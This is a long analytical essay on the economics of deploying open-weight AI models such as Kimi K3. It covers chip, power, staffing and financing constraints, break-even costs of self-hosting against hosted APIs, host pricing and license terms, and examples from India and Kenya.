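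Dawan Africa (2026), an African news outlet, warned in June that owning a model's weights "is not the same as owning a functioning system." That month, Zhipu's GLM 5.2 came within a percent of the leading American systems on key tests at a fifth of the price, and supporters of free models were saying that a bank in Nairobi could now download the weights, run them on local servers and stop renting from foreign clouds. The article accepts that reasoning but notes that the bank also needs reliable power and connectivity, engineers who can monitor and update the system, and clear rules about liability when it fails. A cheaper model doesn't reduce the cost of meeting these needs. When cloud computing became cheap, most of the benefit went to organizations that already had engineers.

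### The scarcest input sets the limit

Economists call two inputs complements when having more of one makes the other more useful. In the strictest version, inputs work only in fixed proportions, as a car needs one engine and four wheels. For AI chips, that means:

chips running = the smallest of (chips owned, chips the power supply can feed, chips the budget can cover, chips the staff can look after)

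Suppose the smaller country in the earlier example accepts the 50,000 chips. In this table, 2 kilowatts per chip is realistic and the other numbers are invented.

| Input | What the country has | What the chips need | Chips it can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 50,000 | | 50,000 |
| Reliable power | 30 megawatts | 2 kilowatts each | 15,000 |
| Yearly budget | $300 million | $15,000 each | 20,000 |
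| Engineers | 40 | One for every 250 chips | 10,000 |

The country can run only 10,000 chips, because its 40 engineers can't look after more. The other 40,000 stay in a warehouse, and a second shipment would too. If the country hires 20 more engineers, it can run 15,000 chips before it runs out of electricity. If it then doubles its power supply and hires another 40 engineers, its budget limits it to 20,000 chips.

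This lowers the value of the offer. With a strong free model, the 50,000 chips were worth 130 to the smaller country and its best alternative was worth 30, so it would accept a burden of up to 100. If 10,000 working chips bring half the value of 50,000, because the country puts its most important work first, the offer is worth 65 and the country will accept a burden of at most 35. The chip-holding state would gain nothing by doubling the shipment and would do better to send engineers.

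The table is too strict, because real inputs can partly replace each other. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China as the leader in energy and the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in chips. China can use some of its electricity to make up for weaker chips. According to a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the company would need four of Huawei's 950 chips to match one Nvidia GB300. Running four chips in place of one takes more power and more engineering, but a company that has both can do it.

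A country can't do much about its grid or its universities within a year, so the proportions are nearly fixed over that period. Over ten years, a rich government can build power stations and train or recruit staff. The Gulf states started with energy and money and went to Washington for the chips.

### Electricity costs little but takes years to arrange

Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a cabinet that holds 72 AI chips and their supporting processors and network equipment, draws about 120 kilowatts. Running it all year takes 1.05 million kilowatt-hours. Cooling and other losses might add a fifth, bringing the total to about 1.26 million. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $126,000.

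The chips cost far more than the electricity. Sellers on a Chinese second-hand marketplace have listed Nvidia's eight-chip DGX B300 server for nearly $3 million, about eight times the American price, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026). That implies an American price of about $370,000. At that price, nine servers, with 72 chips in total, would cost about $3.3 million, or about $670,000 a year if they last five years. If the price of electricity doubled, the combined bill for chips and power would rise by only about 16 percent.

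An owner whose chips sit idle for a year waiting for a grid connection loses that $670,000, enough to pay for five years of electricity. Most owners would therefore pay double for power, but often nobody can deliver it in time at any price.

In April 2026, the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* put the electricity use of the world's data centers at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and projected 950 by 2030. The agency's *World Energy Outlook*, published on November 19, raises that projection to 1,000, with AI data centers responsible for about three-quarters of the growth, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

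Even 950 terawatt-hours would be only about 3 percent of the world's electricity demand. The hard part is bringing enough of it to one place. According to the November outlook, the data centers planned in Denmark, Finland, Texas and Northern Virginia would need far more power than the local grids can now support at peak, and companies won't build all of them. These are rich places with good grids. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* explains that a renewable power plant takes one to five years to build, about as long as some very large data centers, while transmission work can take three to five times longer.

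In February 2026, more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects, including wind and solar farms as well as data centers, were waiting for a grid connection, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. The agency thought better grid equipment and more flexible rules could connect up to 1,600 gigawatts of them fairly soon. Under a flexible connection, a data center gets power earlier and in return uses less when the grid is short of power.

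Some developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own power, usually from gas. The IEA calculates that such a site must build generating capacity 30 to 70 percent above its demand, because that demand fluctuates and the site has no grid to fall back on when a turbine fails. As of April, companies had proposed 70 gigawatts of on-site power but were building only 5.6, nearly all of it in the United States.

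Tom's Hardware introduced the November figures by saying that power grids, not AI chips, were the real bottleneck. The IEA lists advanced chip packaging and memory chips as bottlenecks alongside power equipment, but power equipment takes longer to get. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter post by currentclimatedp, gives the agency's lead times as five years for a gas turbine, two to three for a transformer, and one to two for high-end memory. A country that ordered everything today might get its chips three years before it had the power to run them.

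### Whether Chinese AI companies lack money or chips

China has its own chip industry and the best free models, but Endeavour Tian and Logan Wright of the research firm Rhodium Group think a shortage of money will hold it back more than a shortage of chips. In a September 2026 study of how Chinese companies pay for AI, they expected the combined AI infrastructure spending of 13 listed companies to double this year to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), and to pass 1.2 trillion yuan in 2027. Revenue from the companies' AI labs covers less than 8 percent of this year's spending. Most of the debate has been about American chip controls, but Wright told the New York Times that financing constraints "will be probably more decisive" in the long run.

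Rhodium estimated that China's AI models together bring in about $10.7 billion a year. Expansión's *Los modelos chinos de IA generan 10 veces menos ingresos* (2026) gives Rhodium's figures for individual companies: about $65 billion for Anthropic, $40 billion for OpenAI, $4 billion for ByteDance and $2.4 billion for Alibaba. Rhodium warns that these annual rates are rough measures of fast-growing companies. Zhipu's revenue reached $1.6 billion in August after rising twentyfold since January.

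Free weights are part of the reason for the gap. Zhipu (Z.ai) released GLM-5.3 Flash in August, and by November about 20 other hosts were charging less for it than Z.ai was. Moonshot and Alibaba are now trying to get a share of the revenue from large companies that use their free models, and Moonshot has discussed this with Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

Chinese companies also pay more for capital. The credit-rating agency Moody's found that American cloud companies, which have higher share prices and a deeper market for safe corporate debt, can raise money on much better terms, according to Caixin Global (2026). The six largest American providers have committed about $1.2 trillion to data center leases, over $820 billion of it for leases that haven't started.

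Others think Chinese companies have money but can't find enough to spend it on. The Hindustan Times' *How China gets better bang for its buck than America in AI* (2026) argued in August that American restrictions keep Chinese companies from buying the best chips, while their own government discourages them from buying the second-best. Alibaba had said it would invest $53 billion between 2026 and 2028, much less than Amazon's budget, but according to the article, the company probably couldn't find enough chips to spend it all. Weak demand is another constraint, since Chinese businesses spend less than a tenth as much on software as American ones.

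The size of the spending gap depends on what one counts, as it did with chips. Chinese big-tech companies will spend about an eighth as much as American ones this year, but a Chinese research team affiliated with the China Finance 40 Forum estimated that China's total AI spending would reach $220 billion, about a quarter of the American figure. The team included other companies' spending and the cost of running models, according to The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026).

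The two explanations are hard to separate, because a shortage of chips raises their price. At the prices on that second-hand marketplace, a Chinese company with $100 million could buy about 33 of the B300 servers, while an American company could buy about 270. "We simply can't afford to train the largest models available right now," Liang told DeepSeek's investors. Export controls are part of the reason, because they have made the best chips so expensive in China. Rhodium's claim probably fits independent labs better than Alibaba or Tencent, which have other income. But the big companies' finances have also worsened since the summer. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent now spend more cash than they take in, and China's STAR 50 index of technology shares has fallen 43 percent since late July.

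A country that only runs a free model avoids most of these costs because it doesn't train anything. But someone has to pay to train each new free model, and the companies that do are the ones short of money.

### What it took to start Kimi K3

In July 2026, a user of Kimi K3 posted a detailed account on Moonshot AI's page for the model, hoping to save others time. The user had two servers, each with eight Nvidia H200 chips, for a total of about 2.2 terabytes of chip memory. That was easily enough for K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights.

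The first attempt used vLLM, a popular free program for running models. It should have put about 98 gigabytes of weights on each chip but put 130, which left too little memory for users' conversations. The user then tried 32 chips, which should have halved the load on each, but the load fell only to 127 gigabytes. The program was apparently placing a full copy of some large component on every chip, so buying more chips would not have solved the problem.

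A second program, SGLang, worked after two fixes. The network cards in the two servers had different names, so the user wrote a script to find the right one on each machine. Then the processes for all 16 chips crashed because they tried to write the same temporary file to a shared disk, so the user gave each process its own folder on a local disk. Both fixes are easy for someone who knows these systems, but either could take a good office IT department days.

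The working system produced 16.8 tokens a second for one user and 147 in total for 54 users at once. That is about nine tokens a second per chip, compared with 1,000 for the invented chip in the earlier example. Much of the difference comes from the hardware, since the H200 has no circuits for K3's compressed number format and has to convert the weights while running. The total was also still rising at 54 users, and the person running the system expected other settings to give more. A good team would get many more answers out of the same 16 chips, so a country can make up for some missing chips with skilled people.

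The account dates from K3's first days, and free software improves quickly. Once a programmer in California or Beijing fixes the vLLM bug, a ministry in Lima gets the fix for free, so each country needs fewer experts. But a government that wants to stay near the frontier has to install a new model every few months, and some of the same problems return each time.

Good data on where these people work are scarce. The best-known count covers researchers, a different but overlapping group. The think tank MacroPolo found that among the top fifth of AI researchers in 2022, 42 percent worked in the United States, 28 percent in China and 30 percent elsewhere. Some likely customers are short of skills too. In an IEA survey of energy companies, a lack of digital skills was the largest barrier to using more AI.

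Engineers may go where the chips are. The Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* quotes a Shanghai investor's warning that talent could follow computing power out of China. If so, a country that accepts a large shipment of chips might find engineers, though not electricity, easier to get afterward, and a shortage of engineers would be a weaker reason to refuse the shipment than the table suggests.

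### India and Kenya

India's government has tried to solve the money problem by paying part of the rent on AI chips. Under its IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024, private cloud companies own and run the chips, and the state pays up to 40 percent of the price for startups, researchers and public agencies. The booking website opened a year later. By the end of 2025, the pool had grown to about 38,000 chips of various makes, against an original target of 10,000, and users paid an average of about 65 rupees (75 cents) an hour. Sarvam AI, a startup the government chose to build a model for Indian languages, received 4,096 of Nvidia's H100 chips for six months.

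At 2 kilowatts per chip, the whole pool needs about 76 megawatts. India's peak electricity demand is around 250 gigawatts, so the chips would use about 0.03 percent of it, spread over many sites. A particular data center may still have to wait for a grid connection, but the pool won't cause a national power shortage.

The subsidy is more likely to run short. If users pay 65 rupees an hour for a chip after a 40 percent discount, the state adds about 43 rupees. With all 38,000 chips in use all year, that comes to about 14 billion rupees. The mission set aside about 46 billion for computing over five years, and three years of full use would take nearly all of it. India could probably find the money for more, so an offer of additional chips would be worth something to it.

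Kenya would reach the limits of its grid much sooner. Its peak demand is about 2.4 gigawatts, roughly a hundredth of India's. In May 2024, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced plans for a data center in Kenya's geothermal fields at Olkaria, starting at 100 megawatts and growing to a gigawatt. The first phase could run about 50,000 chips, as many as in the invented offer, and would draw power equal to about 4 percent of the country's peak demand. The full project would draw more than 40 percent.

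According to the IEA, power demand from an AI data center also swings repeatedly by more than half of the site's rated capacity within a second. If all of a 100-megawatt site did this at once, Kenya's grid would have to absorb a 50-megawatt change, or 2 percent of its peak demand, unless the site had large batteries. The same swing would be about 0.02 percent of India's peak.

Electricity is a small part of the bill only in countries with a reliable grid. Sub-Saharan African countries average 87 blackouts a year, against one in North America, according to a 2025 Brookings essay. Kimi K3 took 13 minutes to load on the 16 H200s, so 87 restarts would take about 19 hours a year. Backup power is the bigger problem. If diesel generators had to run all the time and produced electricity at, say, 40 cents per kilowatt-hour, the 72-chip cabinet's yearly power bill would rise from $126,000 to about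 $500,000, not far below the yearly cost of the chips.

Few African engineers get a chance to learn to run these systems. Brookings cites a survey of data scientists on Zindi, an African platform for data science competitions. Only 1 percent had graphics chips on their premises. Another 4 percent paid for chips in the cloud, and most of them couldn't afford more than $1,000 a month. The other 95 percent used ordinary laptops or free online tools. At India's subsidized price, $1,000 a month would rent nearly two chips around the clock. An African pool like India's could therefore train engineers at modest cost, and the chips could sit in a data center with steady power, in another country if necessary.

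Kenya's situation is common among developing countries. According to the IEA's *Understanding the energy-AI nexus*, developing countries other than China have over two-thirds of the world's people but less than a third of its electricity generation and less than a tenth of its data center capacity. If offered 50,000 chips, many of them might reasonably ask for a power line first.

### Renting the whole package by the token

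Supporters of free models can reply that Kenya needs none of this. A government office in Nairobi can send its questions to a host abroad that runs an open-weight model, and the price per token covers the host's chips, electricity, building and engineers. The office needs only an internet connection, a budget and a few programmers. Kenya would pay for the tokens it used and would own no equipment that could stand idle.

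This reply seems right for most office work. Internet connections are a limit only in the poorest places. Brookings reports that fewer than 13 percent of people in South Sudan, Burundi and the Central African Republic use the internet, but a government needs to connect only its offices, not the whole population.

The office gives up control in exchange, because the host sees its requests and can close its account. The office can move an open model to another host, but most AI computing power is in the United States, so many hosts may have to obey the same government. If Washington ordered them to stop serving Kenya, having many hosts to choose from would not help much.

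Hosting companies can also run out of capacity. In August, some services from Zhipu and from Alibaba's cloud business sold out within minutes. A small foreign customer has little influence over who gets served first, but owning even a few chips guarantees it some computing capacity.

A country can run confidential work, such as a ministry's, on its own chips and send the rest to hosts abroad. The ministry in the earlier example needed 500 chips to give each of 10,000 officials an agent. Those chips need about one megawatt, which a country with frequent blackouts can back up with a few generators. Staff is harder to scale down, since keeping one engineer on duty at all hours takes about five people whether they look after 500 chips or 1,000.

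Hosted inference also gives the supplying state more power in an access bargain, because the state can cut off the service the same day but can't easily disable 50,000 chips it has already sent to Kenya. Countries without enough electricity or engineers have little reason to concede much for a shipment of chips, but they may come to depend more heavily on states that have plenty of chips and can run them.

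## What it costs to run a free model on your own hardware

Control is a good reason for a government to run a model on its own chips instead of buying output by the token from a foreign host, and some governments will pay for that control. Their cost per token depends mostly on how busy they keep the chips, because an idle chip costs nearly as much as a working one.

### The hardware for one copy of Kimi K3

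Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes. They would take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each, but Moonshot left some parts of the model uncompressed, including the attention layers, which relate each token to the earlier ones. This comes from a profile of the model by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry.

Moonshot recommends running K3 on 64 or more linked AI chips. The weights would fit on far fewer, but K3 uses only 16 of its 896 experts for each token. When the experts are spread over many chips, each chip holds a few and processes tokens for them from many users in bigger batches. SemiAnalysis measured the gain on Kimi K2.5, an older and smaller Moonshot model. A rack of 72 linked GB200 chips produced 12,500 tokens a second per chip, compared with about 4,000 per chip for a pool of 16 ordinary B200 chips.

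Smaller installations also work. Nvidia's deployment guide describes running one copy of K3 on 16 GB200 chips or 32 of the older H200s. In *Kimi K3 from day zero*, the hosting company Umans describes serving it from two servers with eight Nvidia B300s each. Spheron, which rents out chips, ran the successor model K3.1 Pro on one such server and dismissed Moonshot's recommendation as "a footnote." Spheron benefits if customers think they can run a giant model, but the memory figures support its claim. Eight B300s have 2.3 terabytes of memory, which leaves about 0.7 terabytes for users' conversations once the model is loaded.

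### The yearly bill

SemiAnalysis' cost comparison of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips puts the GB300 at $2.31 per chip-hour. At that rate, a rack of 72 would cost $166 an hour, or about $1.46 million a year.

SemiAnalysis estimates that a hyperscaler, one of the few giant cloud companies, pays $2.26 per hour in total to own and run a B300 chip. The hardware alone comes to $1.06 per chip-hour over five years, based on the American price of about $370,000 for an eight-chip server. Financing, buildings, network equipment and power presumably make up the difference.

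Smaller customers usually rent, and renting costs more. Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, uses Microsoft Azure's list price of $6.98 an hour for an H100, about six times the $1.17 an hour that SemiAnalysis estimates a hyperscaler pays. Patil adds that customers who reserve chips in advance, or accept possible interruptions, pay 30 to 70 percent of the list price, which is still at least 1.8 times the hyperscaler's cost. If the markup on a GB300 rack is similar, a small customer would pay between $2.6 million and $8.7 million a year to rent one.

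### Paying for idle chips

Utilization is the share of a chip's possible output that somebody actually uses. It enters the cost of a token like this:

cost per token = hourly cost ÷ (tokens per hour at full load × utilization)

SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on GB200 NVL72* reports 4,579 tokens a second per chip when each user receives 50 tokens a second. At that rate, a rack of 72 chips processes about 1.19 billion tokens an hour. The GB300 is slightly newer than the GB200 and has more memory, so a GB300 rack should do at least as well.

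At full load, the $166 rack processes a million tokens for 14 cents. The cost rises to 18 cents at 80 percent utilization and $1.40 at 10 percent, because the owner's bill stays almost the same.

Patil measured this effect by sending between 1 and 200 requests a second to open models on H100 chips, each with 512 tokens of input and 256 of output. Mixtral 8x7B, an older mixture-of-experts model, cost $15.25 per million output tokens at one request a second and $0.87 at 25. Across three models, costs ranged from $0.21 to $15.25. Patil also found that the standard measure of chip use can be misleading. It counts the share of time the chip is doing anything, so it can be high even when the chip is serving one request and could serve dozens more.

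One request a second adds up to 86,400 a day, which is a lot for an office. A ministry whose 300 employees each sent 20 requests a day would send 6,000. On Patil's two H100s, which cost $335 a day, the ministry would pay about $218 per million output tokens. No cloud company could sell at that price, but it works out to only $1.12 per employee per day, which may be a bargain if the ministry's files are secret.

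Office hours also limit how much a rack is used. Even a rack that ran at full capacity throughout a 40-hour work week would average only 24 percent utilization over the whole week. Reaching 80 percent requires running jobs at night, such as translating archives or checking software for flaws. Hosts have the same problem and offer discounts to fill the quiet hours. According to Moonshot AI's *Model Pricing*, jobs that can wait cost 60 percent of the normal price. Doubleword, another host, halves its price for K3 if the customer can wait up to 24 hours.

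### Breaking even with Moonshot's own service

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Pricing Explained* lists prices per million tokens of $3 for new input, $0.30 for cached input, and $15 for output. Cached input is text from earlier in the conversation, which costs less because the host has kept the intermediate results.

Suppose a user sends 20 input tokens for every output token, and 18 of the 20 are cached. The average price per million tokens is:

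(2 × $3 + 18 × $0.30 + 1 × $15) ÷ 21 = $1.26

The rack costs $3,992 a day at the hyperscaler's rate. To break even, it has to process about 3.2 billion tokens a day, the amount Moonshot's service would provide for the same money. At the speed SemiAnalysis measured, the rack could process 28.5 billion a day, so it would break even at 11 percent of capacity.

That is probably too optimistic. SemiAnalysis measured the speed on long programming sessions, in which nearly all the input is cached and so needs little computation. A workload with more new text would slow the rack down. A fairer estimate would price the kind of work the benchmark imitates.

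An agent that writes software sends the whole conversation back to the model at every turn. In a hypothetical session, the conversation grows steadily over 200 turns to 100,000 tokens, half of them written by the model. The average turn resends 50,000 tokens, so the session uses about 10 million in all, almost all of them cached. It costs about $3.90 at Moonshot's prices. To break even, the rack would have to handle about 1,030 such sessions a day, which is 36 percent of its capacity.

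The result for smaller buyers is worse. The second and third rows of this table apply the markups on the H100 to the GB300.

| Who pays | Cost per chip-hour | Rack per year | Utilization needed, 20 input tokens per output token | Utilization needed, long programming sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler that owns the rack | $2.31 | $1.46 million | 11% | 36% |
| Renter with the deepest discount | $4.13 | $2.6 million | 20% | 65% |
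| Renter at list price | $13.78 | $8.7 million | 67% | Over 100% |

A customer renting at list price could never save money on long programming sessions, however busy the rack was.

The table leaves out the cost of engineers. Keeping one on duty at all hours takes five. If each cost $100,000 a year, together they would add a third to the hyperscaler's bill for the rack. A single eight-chip B300 server costs about $158,000 a year at the hyperscaler's rate, less than a third of the $500,000 the engineers would cost.

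Moonshot has also cut its prices. Exame's *Kimi K3.1 Pro chega com foco em programação e API mais barata* (2026) reported in October that the new model costs $2 for input and $10 for output, a third less than K3. If the price of cached input also fell by a third, every break-even point in the table rises by half. On that assumption, someone who leased a rack at the deepest discount in July to run long programming sessions had to keep it 65 percent busy to beat Moonshot's prices then, and about 97 percent busy by the end of October. The rack isn't out of date, since K3.1 Pro is the same size as K3 and runs on the same chips.

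However, Moonshot charges separately for storing text in the cache, which the calculation leaves out, so its service costs somewhat more than $1.26 per million tokens.

SemiAnalysis's speeds also suggest that the earlier example was optimistic in assuming that one chip could serve 20 agents at 50 tokens a second each. With 20 input tokens for every output token, only about 218 of the 4,579 tokens a second are output, enough for four agents. The ministry that gave 10,000 officials an agent each would need around 2,300 chips instead of 500 if all the agents wrote without pause. Agents spend much of their time waiting for other programs and for people, so it would probably need fewer.

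### Faster answers cost more

Answers come faster in smaller batches, but each token costs more. SemiAnalysis's results for the Kimi K2 family, which has about a trillion parameters, show how much speed costs on a GB200 rack:

| Tokens per second for each user | Users served at once | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | About 1,203 | $0.058 |
| 103 | About 167 | $0.334 |
| 141 | About 27 | $0.705 |

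Answers that arrive 2.2 times as fast cost 12 times as much per token.

SemiAnalysis labels these costs as per million total tokens, which include the input, in the chart's title, but as per million output tokens in a line of description. The number of users shows that the title is right. At 64 tokens a second each, 1,203 users receive about 77,000 output tokens a second. At $1.86 per chip-hour, a cost of $0.058 per million means that the rack processes about 641,000 tokens a second, eight times as many. Each request in the test had about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, so total tokens should be about nine times output tokens. The same check at the other two speeds gives ratios of about 6.5 and 14, which are rough but far from the ratio of one that output tokens alone would give. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* also uses "total tokens per dollar"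 for the same models.

Reading these figures as output costs would make the model seem nine times cheaper than it is. If the whole cost is assigned to output tokens, the slowest service costs about $0.52 per million and the fastest about $6.30.

SemiAnalysis warns that its figures make some systems look more efficient than they are. These systems use one group of chips to read the input and another to write the answer, but SemiAnalysis divides their output by only one of the two groups.

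K3 is harder to speed up because it's bigger. In SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens*, none of the three types of chip with K3 results could give users 200 tokens a second in long programming sessions. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of the free program vLLM, reports 370 on 16 GB300 chips. Speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next several tokens and the large one checks them all in a single pass, raised the speed from 118. Those 16 chips cost $37 an hour at the hyperscaler's rate, so a user who had them alone at that speed would pay about $28 per million output tokens.

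Moonshot also sells a version of K3.1 Pro that it says is two to three times as fast, at twice the price.

Older chips are slower and more expensive per token. On an H200, the Kimi K2 models cost $0.32 per million total tokens at 24 tokens a second, over five times the GB200's cost for less than half the speed. The person who got K3 running on 16 H200s in its first days reached a total of 147 tokens a second across 54 users. At the hyperscaler's rate of $1.22 per chip-hour, that comes to $37 per million output tokens, more than twice Moonshot's price. Better settings would have lowered the cost, but a small team with older chips can easily pay more to run a free model than the developer charges for the same model, hardware included.

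### Why studies of self-hosting disagree

Researchers have worked out when owning hardware beats paying by the token, and their answers run from nine days to never.

| Study | Hardware | Assumed load | Price to beat, per million tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, 2025 | Bought: $2,000 consumer cards or $15,000 A100s | Full speed, about 160 hours a month | $10 to $75 for output from closed models | Pays off in 0.3 to 69 months |
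| Knoop and Holtmann, January 2026 | Bought: consumer cards costing up to $2,000 | 30 million tokens a day | Cheap hosted models | Pays off in under four months |
| Olympio and colleagues, October 2026 | Rented: one A100 at $3.07 an hour | 70% utilization | $0.15 to $0.60 | Doesn't pay off |

Estimates of the cost of running a free model differ largely because hardware costs differ. A $2,000 card that runs continuously for two years costs 11 cents an hour, plus 7 cents for electricity at American prices. Renting an A100 costs 17 times as much, though both can run a small model.

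The price of the closed model matters as much. Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, calculated that 16 A100s running Kimi K2, a $240,000 purchase, would pay off in 8.7 months against Claude Opus 4 and in 69 months against GPT-5. Only the closed model's price differed between the two results. They also assumed two output tokens for every input token, which favors buying because output tokens cost more. Agents use far more input than output.

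A buyer who is content with an open model can also pay another company to host it, an option Pan's group didn't price. Artificial Analysis lists 15 hosts for the later Kimi K2.5, and the five cheapest charge an average of $0.90 to $1.07 per million tokens. The 16 A100s in the study produce about 507 million tokens a month. At a dollar per million, they would save the buyer about $500 a month, and recovering their $240,000 cost would take some 40 years. The study's output-heavy mix would raise the hosted price and shorten that time, but the chips would still wear out first.

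Knoop and Holtmann (2026), in *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, tested models of 8 to 27 billion parameters on gaming graphics cards. Electricity cost between $0.001 and $0.04 per million tokens, and electricity and hardware together cost about $0.02 to $0.09. At 30 million tokens a day, a $2,000 card handles 3.6 billion tokens in four months, so it pays for itself in that time only if it saves about 55 cents per million. If the alternative is a host that charges 15 cents per million, the card takes about 15 months to pay for itself. Thirty million tokens a day is also a high load for a small office, equal to 15,000 questions if each question and its answer take 2,000 tokens.

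Olympio, Servera Bondroit and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking*, reached the opposite conclusion with models of about the same size. They calculated that an A100 rented for $2,241 a month would have to process 3.7 billion tokens in that month to cost less than a host charging $0.60 per million, and 14.9 billion to cost less than one charging $0.15. They put its actual output at about 288 million tokens a month.

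That last figure looks much too low. In the same experiments, 200 people using the chip at once each received between 21 and 26 tokens a second, or more than 4,000 in total. At 70 percent utilization, that would come to at least 7.6 billion tokens a month. At that volume, a rented A100 is cheaper than a host charging 60 cents but more expensive than one charging 15 cents. The disagreement with Knoop and Holtmann is then mostly due to the difference between buying and renting.

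None of the three calculations includes staff costs. This hardly matters to a company that already employs server technicians, but a country starting from nothing would have to hire them.

### From one graphics card to a rack

| Hardware | Memory | Approximate cost | What it can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX 5090 graphics card | 32 GB | $2,000 | Models of about 30 billion parameters |
| Two A100s | 160 GB | $30,000 | Models of about 120 billion |
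| Sixteen A100s | 1.3 TB | $240,000 | Kimi K2, with a trillion |
| One server with eight B300s | 2.3 TB | $370,000 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, for a limited number of users |
| One rack of 72 GB300s | 20.7 TB | $1.46 million a year | Kimi K3, for up to about 2,800 long programming sessions a day |

The A100 and RTX 5090 prices are Pan's from 2025 and cover only the chips, without the servers around them.

A single graphics card is enough for a lot of office work. Knoop and Holtmann tested answering questions from long documents, switching between versions of a model trained for different departments, and handling many short requests at once. The cheapest cards gave the most short answers per dollar. Only quick answers from long documents required the $2,000 card. Compressing the weights to 4 bits made the models 1.6 times as fast and reduced their quality by 2 to 4 percent.

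In 2025, Pan's group found that medium-sized models, which needed one or two A100s, scored less than 10 percent below the large ones. Many organizations could reasonably have chosen a medium-sized model, especially for simple work. According to the Hindustan Times, the average task in Artificial Analysis's tests cost $0.04 with DeepSeek's most capable model and $0.95 with K3 in July.

Moving up to K3, the best free model, is expensive. A small country pays about $370,000 for an eight-chip server and five salaries a year before it can use the model, and it needs a second server to keep working when the first one breaks.

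### What rival hosts charge for the same model

On October 5, 2026, ModelIndex.ai's *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 26 offers of Kimi K3 from 21 companies. This table shows some of them, with the average price for 20 input tokens per output token and 90 percent of the input tokens cached.

| Host | New input | Cached input | Output | Average per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decart | $1.80 | $0.18 | $9.00 | $0.75 |
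| InferenceNet | $0.67 | $0.22 | $14.00 | $0.92 |
| Relace | $0.65 | $0.45 | $13.00 | $1.07 |
| DeepInfra | $2.85 | $0.285 | $14.25 | $1.19 |
| Moonshot and seven others | $3.00 | $0.30 | $15.00 | $1.26 |
| Alibaba | $3.45 | $0.345 | $17.25 | $1.45 |
| Fireworks, priority service | $4.50 | $0.45 | $22.50 | $1.89 |

The most expensive offer for the same weights costs two and a half times as much as the cheapest. Advertised prices can also be misleading. Relace had the lowest price for new input but charged 50% more than Moonshot for cached input. The long programming session that costs $3.90 at Moonshot would cost about $5.20 at Relace and $2.30 at Decart.

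Some cheap providers are slow. InferenceNet's typical customer waited 58 seconds for the first token and then got 7 tokens a second, while Parasail, which charged the same as Moonshot, delivered 235 tokens a second.

Quality varies less between hosts. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* ran the same tests on 11 hosts, which scored between 95 and 101 percent of a reference version's score. One of them, Databricks, accepted conversations of only up to 205,000 tokens, about a fifth of the model's limit. In Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Low) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, which covers the model with its reasoning turned down, none of the seven hosts charged less than Moonshot.

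Cheaper hosts make self-hosting harder to justify. Even the hyperscaler's rack would have to run at about 60 percent utilization on long programming sessions to match Decart's prices. A country that rents chips at a markup would almost always save money by paying Decart to run the model instead.

Moonshot plans to stop offering its K2 models by the end of December 2026. Because the weights are open, a ministry that has built its software around K2.5 can keep using the model through another host.

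### What the Kimi K3 license allows

Large hosts need Moonshot's agreement to sell K3, as they do for K3.1 Pro. The Kimi K3 license applies this requirement to companies with more than $20 million of revenue in any 12 months, counting all revenue of the company and its affiliates, not just revenue from K3. Graham Webster and Kevin Xu call this threshold "comically low" in *Kimi's Tightrope*, since nearly every cloud company that resells models exceeds it. Umans serves K3 without such an agreement, presumably because its revenue is below the threshold.

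The agreements may be expensive. Reuters' *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* reported that Moonshot was asking for up to 30 percent of the revenue. At 30 percent, a host charging Moonshot's prices would keep 88 cents of every $1.26. On long programming sessions, where the average price is 39 cents per million tokens, it would keep 27 cents. A hyperscaler at 80 percent utilization spends 18 cents to serve those tokens, so its margin would be thin, and a company that pays twice as much for its chips would have none. That may be why so many hosts charge exactly what Moonshot does.

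An organization owes nothing for running K3 for its own staff, or for building it into a product, such as a tax program with an assistant, as long as customers can use K3 only through that feature. If such a product has more than 100 million monthly users or brings in over $20 million a month, it must display the name "Kimi K3" prominently.

The agreement also doesn't cover renting out chips to customers who load the model themselves. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, tells customers to bring their own K3 license and weights.

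The license is awkward for a country that wants one national AI service. To keep a rack busy, the government would want to share it among ministries, universities and local companies. But if outsiders can send the model whatever they like, the service seems to need Moonshot's agreement, especially if a state-owned telephone company with more than $20 million in revenue runs it. The license doesn't specify how to count a government's revenue. Each institution could avoid the question by running its own copy, but each would then need its own eight-chip server, and most of those servers would be idle at night.

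## Whether demand for computing outruns its falling cost

A country that can't afford to run Kimi K3 today may be able to run an equally good model later, because developers keep finding ways to get the same answers with less computing. If that continues, a model as good as K3 will eventually run on one graphics card. A state that controls chips would then have little to offer a government that wanted only K3's abilities. Chips will stay scarce only if people find new uses for them faster than the cost of existing uses falls.

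The chip time a country needs is the number of tasks multiplied by the chip time each one takes. As an invented example, suppose the time per task falls to a tenth in a year while the world's stock of chips doubles. The world can then do 20 times as many tasks. If people want only 10 times as many, half the chips stand idle, but if they want 40 times as many, either half the requests go unanswered or prices rise until enough customers give up.

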